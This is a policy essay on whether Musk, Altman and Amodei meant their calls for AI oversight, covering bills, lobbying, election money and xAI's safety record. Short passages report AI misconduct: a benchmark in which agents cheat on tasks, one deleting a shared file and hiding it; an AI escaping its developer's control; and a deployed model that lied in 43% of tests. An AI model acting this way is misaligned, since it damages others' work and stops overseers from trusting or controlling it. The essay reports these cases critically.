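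A leader who objects on principle should also be able to describe an AI law he would accept. Many opponents of SB 1047 said it was too burdensome and they would prefer transparency. SB 53 then required little beyond transparency, so their response to it is good evidence of whether they meant what they said. Even an investor who believes AI poses no danger should say what accident would convince him otherwise.

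## Elon Musk's record, 2014 to 2026

Musk has at different times asked for a regulator, a pause, a referee and freedom from interference, so people can quote him in support of almost any AI policy. He is a good subject for the six tests because his record starts before he had an AI company and continues through the years when he had one to protect.

### Warnings before he had an AI company

Speaking at MIT in October 2014, Musk said AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) still presented as a quote of the day twelve years later in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. Musk was referring to stories in which a man is sure he can control the demon he summons, but is wrong. In the same answer, he said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory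 oversight, perhaps both national and international.

Musk had little to gain by saying this. He said he had invested in DeepMind mainly to monitor it, but Google had bought the company that January. Tesla was starting to sell driver-assistance software, which a strict AI law might have hindered. His request was vague, but hardly anyone had a precise proposal in 2014.

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. That December he and his co-founders launched OpenAI. Their emails show that they wanted someone other than Google to develop the technology first. The backers pledged $1 billion, of which Musk eventually gave about $38 million. This private response to the danger needed no regulator, and it added another competitor to the race to develop AI. But Musk did not treat it as a substitute for government action.

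Musk made his fullest case for regulation in July 2017, at a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island. He told the governors that governments usually create a regulator after a run of accidents and a public outcry. He said this works for cars, aircraft and medicines because their failures harm some people without threatening society as a whole. He thought AI was a rare exception, and that if governments waited to react, they would be too late.

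Doug Ducey, then the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk replied that an agency should first understand what companies were doing and only then write rules. He expected most AI companies to complain that regulation would stop innovation or drive it to China, and he thought they would be wrong. He said companies could not slow down by themselves because shareholders would ask why a rival was moving faster, so a regulator had to slow everyone at once.

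Musk's proposal was specific enough to discuss seriously. It set out who should follow the rules, who should check compliance and in what order, but not what would happen to a company that refused. The rules would have covered both Tesla and OpenAI. Musk had been asking for oversight since before OpenAI existed, which counts against the cynical reading that he wanted a general slowdown because it would hurt Google, the leader in the field, the most.

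In March 2018, shortly after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk again asked for a public body to oversee AI. That September he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI, that nobody had listened, and that he had become more fatalistic. He also said he had met President Obama solely to warn him about AI. If so, he was asking for much the same thing in private as in public. In February 2020 he wrote that every organisation developing advanced AI should be regulated, "including Tesla".

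### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

On 9 March 2023 Musk registered a company called X.AI in Nevada, with himself as its only director. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with his signature near the top. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if companies did not agree to it quickly. It also asked for new regulators, independent audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

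The Information reported in late February that Musk was approaching researchers about a laboratory to rival OpenAI, so attentive readers of the letter could have known that he was preparing to compete. The press did not learn until April that he had already registered a company when the letter appeared. News outlets also reported that month that he had bought thousands of the processors used to train large models.

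The pause would hardly have affected xAI. The company had no model in March and released its first, Grok-1, in November, after a six-month pause would have ended. Grok-1 was also weaker than GPT-4, so xAI could have trained it during the pause without breaking the terms. OpenAI, however, would have had to stop work on a successor to GPT-4 while Musk hired engineers and bought chips.

Musk has given an innocent explanation for signing the letter. In a deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that it seemed a good idea and that he wanted people to prioritize safety. He also wrote that he had known the letter would be futile but wanted to be on record as recommending a pause. If he expected nobody to stop, he cannot have been counting on a six-month head start, but he also gave up nothing by signing.

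When Musk presented xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since that seemed unrealistic, he wanted to build a safer kind. This was also the argument for OpenAI eight years earlier, and it is at least consistent with what he told Rogan. His signing of the pause letter is weak evidence about his motives, because it fits nine years of earlier warnings but required nothing of him. It is also weak evidence about the merits of a pause, since thousands of people with no AI company signed too.

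### The referee

That September, Senate leaders held a closed meeting with technology executives. *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Musk warned that AI could threaten civilisation. When Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked whether government needed to regulate AI, every executive present raised a hand. They included the heads of companies that later fought SB 1047, so the show of hands cannot be used to tell which executives were sincere.

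Musk told reporters afterwards that AI needed a referee. At the British government's AI summit in November, he described an independent third party that could watch the leading companies and raise the alarm if it saw something worrying. He told Rishi Sunak that regulation would be annoying, but that people had learned over the years that having a referee is a good thing. He wanted this body to gain insight before it exercised oversight, the same order he had proposed to the governors. But it would be weaker than the regulator he described in 2017, because he did not propose giving it the power to make everyone slow down.

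In August 2024 Musk wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, which he called a tough decision and expected to upset some people. The bill's safety requirements would have applied to the very large models xAI was preparing to train in Memphis, making this the clearest case of Musk backing a bill that would bind his own company. OpenAI, Google and Meta were opposing the bill at the time.

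### Influence in Washington and Brussels

Musk spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House project to cut federal spending and staff. No owner of an AI company had ever had so much influence over the American government. In February 2025 he still put the chance of annihilation by AI at 20%.

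Musk is not known to have used that influence to ask for an AI regulator. The administration's job cuts reached the road-safety agency that regulates Tesla, including its small office for automated vehicles, and early reports suggested the cuts might eliminate much of the government's AI testing office. Musk was not responsible for everything the administration did about AI, since his job was to cut spending and David Sacks was in charge of AI policy. But he did get involved when a competitor was getting ahead. Within a day of Trump announcing Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, Musk said publicly that they did not have the money. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that he had tried to block an OpenAI data-centre deal in the United Arab Emirates unless xAI was included.

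At the end of July 2025, Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter deals with catastrophic risks, and the other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. xAI called other parts of the law and the code very harmful to innovation, and described the copyright rules as overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta did not sign any of it.

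Signing only the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice is what one would expect from someone who feared catastrophe and disliked regulation. The chapter imposes real work, including risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and xAI could have refused the whole code, as Meta did. It is odd that xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, which mainly asks developers to document their models and give regulators the details on request. Musk had said for years that government should begin by gaining insight into AI, and signing would have been an easy way to provide some. In December 2025 xAI also sued California over a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it would give away trade secrets.

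### The trial against OpenAI

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity meant to develop AI safely into a business to enrich themselves. In his original complaint, he called artificial general intelligence a grave threat to humanity and presented OpenAI's pursuit of profit as part of the danger. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026.

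Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want the case to become a trial of AI's dangers. With the jury out of the room, she said it was ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks his side described, and that she suspected plenty of people would not want to leave humanity's future in his hands either. Under questioning, Musk conceded that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own.

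The jury decided in May that Musk had sued too late, which ended what Tabios describes as a $150 billion claim. It therefore did not decide whether seeking profit had made OpenAI more dangerous. Losing on a deadline also does not show that Musk brought the case in bad faith, and it counts in his favour that he had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's non-profit arm rather than to him.

Other facts count against him. In February 2025, he and other investors bid $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public good alongside profit. It had given up that status by May 2024, three months after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. xAI also sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets, but a judge dismissed that case in June, according to Stempel (2026) in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade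 secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk may well have been sincerely angry about OpenAI's mission, but every outcome he asked for would also have helped a rival company.

### The summer of 2026

On 20 July, Musk recorded the interview with *The Economist* in which he proposed that rival laboratories review one another's models. He said he was still worried about AI but that his "philosophical conclusion" had moved from fear to optimism, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said, adding that people could be sad about it or "join the club".

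Musk's position in 2026 resembles his fatalism of 2018 more than a new philosophy, but his view of officials had changed. In 2017 he responded to their ignorance of AI by proposing an agency that would start by learning about it. In 2026 he cited that ignorance as a reason to leave reviews to competitors. By then Britain had a public institute testing frontier models, which showed that his earlier idea was practical.

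The next day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which an AI system had got out of its developer's control. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk responded to a post about that and other developments by writing "We are in the Singularity", probably meaning the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. He did not publicly toughen his proposal. In the interview he had said when government should step in, but not what evidence would persuade him that review by rivals was not enough.

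Six weeks later he seemed to want less regulation. On 1 September he spoke by video to G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He argued that new technologies should be "default legal" rather than "default illegal", in the wording of a video summary that SmokingJoe (2026) posted on an internet forum, *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots*. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"* that Musk wanted governments to allow new technologies in principle and regulate if problems appear. Musk criticised the European Union in particular and said that an electricity shortage could give China the lead in AI.

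Musk also made a public-interest argument. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026) reports that he compared start-ups to saplings that need protection in a forest of big trees. He thought heavy regulation would favour large companies, because they can get a meeting with a head of government and small ones cannot. Economists have found some support for that worry, but an exemption for small developers would deal with much of it. Musk's own company was not small. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, the deal valued the two together at about $1.25 trillion.

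The speech contradicts what he told the governors in 2017, that waiting for problems to appear was right for most technologies but fatal with AI. In Chapel Hill he recommended waiting, and AI was one of his main subjects. He told the ministers that within 12 to 18 months it would be able to do almost any task that does not involve moving physical objects. If he believes that, he has less reason to recommend waiting than he did in 2017.

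His audience may explain part of this. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American hosts were about to press other G20 countries not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Musk was also talking about robots, power stations and new technology in general, and he may not have meant his rule to cover an AI that could escape human control. But accounts of the speech do not mention him making such an exception, which had been his central argument in 2017.

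Eleven days later Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Bates (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, reports that both Musk and Altman backed him. Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, objects that Musk gave up nothing by saying so, and points out that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the idea in the days after Trump rejected it.

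Grech is right that Musk's reply committed him to little. Musk did not say which of Amodei's proposals he agreed with, or that his own company would adopt any of them. But the reply shows he was willing to side publicly with a competitor on a question where the president disagreed, although Trump's harshest comments came afterwards.

### How xAI has handled safety

Musk has had complete freedom to decide how carefully his own company works. In February 2025, the deadline set by the Seoul commitments, xAI published a draft safety policy that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop. The company promised a revised version within three months but took six.

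xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recalling that Musk had called AI more "dangerous than nukes". The day before the launch, the version of Grok that answers users on X, Musk's social network, had praised Hitler, which xAI blamed on a change to Grok's instructions. An outside security company then tested Grok 4 and judged it "not suitable for enterprises" unless customers added substantial security instructions of their own, according to CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake*.

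xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It contains real tests. The company measured how often Grok answered requests it should have refused, both when users asked plainly and when they tried to trick it. It also used a benchmark called AgentHarm to check how often the model would carry out malicious tasks with the help of software tools.

Under its final safety policy, published the same day, xAI relied partly on a test called MASK to guard against loss of control. MASK checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The policy allowed xAI to deploy a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases, and Grok 4 passed after lying in 43%. That limit does not offer much protection against an AI that deceives its operators.

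xAI was still publishing model cards in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) warns customers not to use the model for decisions in medicine, law or safety-critical systems without human oversight. But in January of that year regulators in several countries investigated the company because Grok had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. Outside reviewers have consistently given xAI poor marks. In July 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, gave it 18%, compared with 35% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Musk had signed, gave xAI a D− in December 2024 and a D in both of its 2025 reports before the F of July 2026.

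The latest evidence is Grok 4.7, which the company released nine days after "Dario is right". *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published under the company's new name, SpaceXAI, describes a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks than for the previous model. Most of that work must have preceded Amodei's essay, so the release does not prove that Musk ignored his own advice. The company says the model has entirely new safeguards and was the best it had tested at refusing dangerous requests. On the company's own benchmark, the model let through only 3.3% of risky hacking requests.

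These figures are about people misusing the model. Musk's oldest fear is that the machine itself will not do what people want, and the security start-up Gray Swan tests something closer to that. In one of the benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI agent gets an ordinary task that it could appear to complete by cheating. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan runs 25 such scenarios several times each. Its results for December 2026 include:

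| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Only one of the 20 models did worse than Grok. The comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra is a little unfair, because OpenAI released it two months later. But Claude Opus 5, which was already on sale when Grok 4.7 came out, cheated less than a third as often. The estimates are imprecise. Another Anthropic model scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, but uncertainty of that size is too small to explain the gap with Grok. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers.

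Cheating on an office task is not a catastrophe, but it is the same kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. Faisal also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. OpenAI's low score shows that a company can greatly reduce the problem while staying at the frontier.

### Two ways to read the record

The kinder reading is that Musk has feared AI since at least 2014 and has never trusted officials to manage it. He has fought the regulators of his car and rocket companies for years, and in September 2024, weeks after supporting SB 1047, he threatened to sue the Federal Aviation Administration for fining SpaceX. Someone with that fear and distrust would want a regulator that watches closely but rarely intervenes. On this reading, he joined the AI race after concluding that nobody would stop it, hoping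 to build something safer.

The harsher reading is that Musk asks for restraint when he is behind and for freedom when he is competing. He wanted everyone to pause in 2023, when he had no model, and he agreed with Amodei in 2026, when Grok trailed Anthropic's best model on several benchmarks that xAI itself published. In between, he sued OpenAI, tried to buy it, and complained about rules that would have cost xAI money.

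| What happened | Fear and distrust | Competitive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for a regulator, 2014 and 2017 | Explains it | Barely explains it |
| Pause letter and founding of xAI, 2023 | Explains it if he thought the race unstoppable | Explains it |
| Support for SB 1047, 2024 | Explains it | Explains part of it |
| No known push for a referee while in government, 2025 | Does not explain it | Explains it |
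| Signing only the EU safety chapter, 2025 | Explains most of it | Explains part of it |
| "Default legal" speech, 2026 | Explains it only if he meant to leave out dangerous AI | Explains it |
| "Dario is right", 2026 | Explains it | Explains it |
| xAI's late reports and poor safety results | Does not explain them | Explains them |

The harsher reading does better in the table partly because it is so flexible. Since 2023 Musk's company has been both behind and competing, so this reading can account for whatever position he takes. But it cannot explain why he went from asking for freedom on 1 September to endorsing a slowdown on 12 September, since xAI's position in the market had not changed in those eleven days. His position on SB 1047 is also hard to explain this way. The bill would have burdened OpenAI, which Musk would have welcomed, but it would also have burdened xAI while he was spending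 billions of dollars to catch up.

The kinder reading is hardest to reconcile with xAI's own conduct. Distrust of officials can justify opposing a law, but not publishing a safety report six weeks late or accepting a model that lies 43% of the time. Musk could have done better without anyone's permission. Competitive pressure might excuse some of this, but Anthropic and OpenAI face the same pressure and have better results. Fear and distrust also fail to explain his months in Washington, when he had influence with the president and could have asked for exactly the kind of light referee he had described.

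Most likely, Musk's fear is real but has had less and less effect on what he does. Before 2023 he asked for rules that would have covered his own companies, so often and so early that self-interest is a poor explanation. Since then, the only substantial constraints he or his company is known to have accepted are SB 1047 and the European safety chapter, both of which date from before August 2025. He committed to nothing in his 2026 statements. He could change that without waiting for any government by giving outside evaluators the access to SpaceXAI that Altman promised them at OpenAI.

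## The AI company chiefs who asked for oversight in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Ten weeks later, Amodei told the same subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. By mid-2025, neither man was asking for the requirement he had proposed.

### Altman's three requests

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave him three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A new agency would license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Before deployment, models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. Independent experts, not just the company or the agency,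 would audit whether models met the standards.

Altman's licensing proposal was narrow, but stricter than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. He also wanted the United States to lead in setting international standards, and thought its influence over the chip supply would help persuade other countries to join.

Altman asked for more oversight than he needed to if he only wanted to look responsible. He could have taken the less demanding position of Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him. She wanted companies to disclose how they trained their models and wanted rules for particular high-risk uses, but she thought existing agencies could already do much of the regulating.

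But when Senator Mazie Hirono asked how a licence would work, Sam Altman told her it was meant for models approaching AGI, which he said might take a long time, and not for what models could do then. OpenAI could therefore have gone on selling GPT-4 without a licence. GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

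### An inspectorate for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about systems far more capable than AGI. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency could inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, demand audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment.

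The three founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year, with the new agency enforcing the limit. Few company chiefs had suggested anything as strict. But the founders proposed introducing the scheme gradually. Companies would start by adopting parts of it voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

They wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold, because they thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. Bryson attacked this exemption as self-serving, and Quartz pointed out that nobody could tell which models it would cover. The IAEA was also a discouraging precedent in one respect, since North Korea had expelled its inspectors and left the agency in 1994.

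The founders proposed a licence without stating the threshold at which it would apply, so it would restrict nobody until someone set one. They could fairly have said that no one in 2023 knew the right number, but that number would have determined when the rule began to cost OpenAI money.

### Amodei's tests

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked the government to keep chips, chipmaking machines and trained models away from hostile countries and criminals. He wanted models to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release, with NIST overseeing the system. He also wanted public money for the science of testing, because he thought existing AI tests were far less developed than those for cars and aircraft.

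He went further than Altman in two ways. He wanted legislation to require tests "for all models", which would have included the next version of Claude. He also accepted that strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, and that this might be necessary. He saw the White House commitments, which Anthropic had joined four days earlier, as a first step and thought a law should make them compulsory.

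Amodei supported his case with a rough calculation. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and better algorithms were doubling what developers got from the same hardware every year. Multiplying these together gives the yearly growth in a model's power, as he measured it:

Slowest: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.6

Fastest: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20

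That is 30- to 400-fold growth over two years, so a law written for 2023's models would be outdated almost immediately.

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed for a biological attack, and found that they could supply some of it, but unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years. Twenty-two months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's biological weapons threshold. By then Amodei was asking Congress for less, which is more awkward because his forecast was good.

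### The objection from open models

Some AI scientists thought licensing was the real danger. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

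Hassabis publicly disagreed, and argued that governments had to start work well before superintelligence was close. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His departure did not fit the theory that companies had invented the danger. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta was giving away its models and a licensing requirement might have stopped it.

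OpenAI's founders had already promised to exempt open-source projects below their threshold. That protects a university or a small start-up, but not someone who wants to publish a very capable model. Nobody can recall a published model, so a regulator that meant to use its power to withdraw licences would have to refuse licences to open models above the threshold.

Ng and LeCun were therefore right that licensing would shut out the most capable open models. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous those models are. LeCun thought the fear of extinction was far-fetched, so he saw only the loss of competition. Amodei listed "uncontrolled release" in his testimony among the ways a dangerous model might reach the wrong people, so for him keeping such models from the public was part of the purpose of licensing.

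O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, raised a different worry, that a focus on superintelligence could mislead lawmakers. He thought most of AI's risks, and the remedies for them, were extensions of familiar ones. This is a better objection to OpenAI's post than to Amodei's testimony, which concentrated on the following two or three years.

### What OpenAI wanted from Europe

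Altman spent the weeks after the hearing touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission to show that OpenAI had been trying to soften the AI Act since 2022.

The draft act set strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight of "high-risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked them to drop an amendment that would have labeled systems high-risk if people might mistake their text or images for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission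 to update systems for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised the company's paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

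The papers are less damaging than the contrast with Altman's tour suggests. OpenAI wrote them before ChatGPT existed, and their argument matches what Altman told Hirono, that current systems needed light regulation and future ones a licence. Some of the requests were sensible, since a rule that delays a safety fix makes people less safe. OpenAI's reported conduct at a meeting in June 2022 is harder to excuse. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company's staff had complained of overregulation without describing what good regulation would look like.

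In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. This was his first public response to the act, which was the closest thing in the world to binding regulation of OpenAI's existing products. He soon retracted the remark and said the company had no plans to leave.

### From licences to preemption

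OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the bill's penalties for breaches that had not yet caused harm, and after they softened the bill, it decided that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own requirements, then praised the law after the governor signed it.

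OpenAI's position changed most in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI plan. The company proposed that developers could voluntarily work with a federal office on the security of their models. In return, the federal government would protect them from state laws on the same subject through preemption. Congress had passed no federal law to replace the state rules, so these developers would have had a voluntary commitment in place of binding regulation.

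Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) contrasted his two appearances and quoted him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe in adopting a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, since a person could reject a heavy-handed system while favouring a light one. But Altman had recommended prior approval to Kennedy two years earlier, and he did not offer Cruz a lighter version.

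Amodei moved in the same direction, but not as far. In June 2025 he wrote in the *New York Times* against a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, while OpenAI was asking for protection from those laws. In the same article he asked for a national transparency law, which would make companies publish test results but would be much weaker than a law requiring their models to pass the tests.

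### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 the argument moved into election campaigns. Both sides used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

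| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Stronger safeguards for frontier AI |
| Money from AI leaders and investors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, with a ban on election use; Amodei, $1 million |
| Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, June 2026 | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
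| General election, November 2026 | Lost all three competitive races it entered | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |

Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Leading the Future gained little from his defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

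Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with his earlier views. He co-wrote the May 2023 post that called for international inspectors with power over the most capable systems. Three years later he was one of the largest donors to a network that spent millions against the co-author of the RAISE Act, a transparency law. The post's exemption for less capable models does not justify this, because the act covers only large developers of frontier models. He may think the rules should be national, but he could also have paid for a campaign for strict national rules. The money came from the Brockmans, not from OpenAI, which has supported the act.

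Anthropic gave two gifts of $20 million each to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the super PACs. When it announced the second in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The condition matters less than it seems to, because paying for a group's policy leaflets frees other donors' money for its campaigns. Other donors provided most of the money at first. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), when Anthropic had given only $20 million.

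In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in Congress. Among AI-focused groups, Gage counted $27.9 million from those that want light regulation and $44.4 million from those that want stricter rules or oppose the AI companies outright.

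The results are easy to overinterpret, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and Republicans lost regardless of which network had paid for their advertisements. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes, except on local matters such as data centres. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cited a poll in *AISN #85* in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living. Stan reports that Altman had said by October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

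### Altman on the six tests

Altman does best on dates, because he asked for regulation in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

Altman's 2023 proposal was also specific. It covered who would need a licence, what tests their models would have to pass, who would check, and what a company would lose if it failed, but it did not set the exact threshold for needing a licence. The proposed agency would have regulated OpenAI, though not for any model it was selling at the time. Altman told Senator John Kennedy that he owned no equity in the company, which weakens the idea that he was protecting his own fortune. But Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and a chief executive also has to consider his investors' money.

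Altman's record on private lobbying is fairly good. OpenAI's European paper made roughly the case he made in public, and reporters have not named him among the main donors to Leading the Future.

Altman's support for oversight has been weakest when legislators were considering a specific rule. He talked of leaving Europe over the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI fought SB 1047. These positions can't be defended on the grounds that he wanted a national or international system instead of a collection of local ones, because he rejected national approval too in his answer to Cruz.

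Altman also never said in advance what would change his mind. A model's ability to copy itself and escape would have been a good trigger for licensing, but he offered it only as an example of something to test for. When he turned against prior approval in 2025, he did not explain which part of his earlier reasoning had been wrong.

### Amodei on the six tests

Amodei has less of an early record than Altman. He helped Altman with the 2015 posts, but he made his own detailed requests only after he had a company to run. His testimony was as detailed as Altman's and franker about the cost. He did not say what score a model would need to pass, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to test models well.

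His rules would have bound Anthropic, some more tightly than others. The company was already testing its models and tightening its security, so a law requiring either would have been a greater burden on less careful rivals. The chip export controls he has supported since 2023 burden Anthropic very little and hold back its Chinese competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) insisted that the policies it was paying to promote were not for its own benefit, because they would bring it more scrutiny. Audits and tests would do so, but the export controls on the same list would not, though they may still be good policy.

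Amodei's record on AI bills is better than Altman's but uneven. Supporting SB 53 was easy, since the law mostly required what Anthropic already did. Opposing the ten-year ban on state AI laws took more courage, because it annoyed an administration that buys AI and can punish companies. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 counts against him, because it asked California not to penalise a developer until something had gone wrong, whereas in 2023 he had wanted models to pass tests before release.

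No known document shows Anthropic privately lobbying against what Amodei was asking for in public. He gave the Senate a forecast with a date but did not say what should happen if it came true.

His later claim that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers also needs some correction. In his 2023 testimony, he asked for tests of biological and cyber misuse and suggested testing whether a system could escape control. These dangers are three of the four risks in his 2026 plan. The best defence of his claim is that naming a danger is easier than writing a fair test for it, and he did warn the senators that the tests were immature.

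### Why they asked for less

New evidence does not explain the change of mind well. Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 without a catastrophe, which is reassuring about the models of the time, but Altman had never wanted to license those. The news about more capable models was worse. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. By the reasoning Altman gave Hirono, the time for a licence was getting nearer.

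Altman could point to DeepSeek's R1 model, which had shown in January 2025 that Chinese developers were close behind. That was a reason to avoid a long delay but not to avoid quick tests, and he gave Cruz no sign that he would accept quick tests either.

The change of government explains more. The day after President Trump took office, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate. A company that wanted the new administration's help had a reason to talk about winning and to stop talking about licences. The change probably also explains the request for preemption, which answered an invitation from that administration. But Altman's retreat began under Biden. He had been playing down the need for heavy regulation since November 2023, and OpenAI fought SB 1047 the summer before the election.

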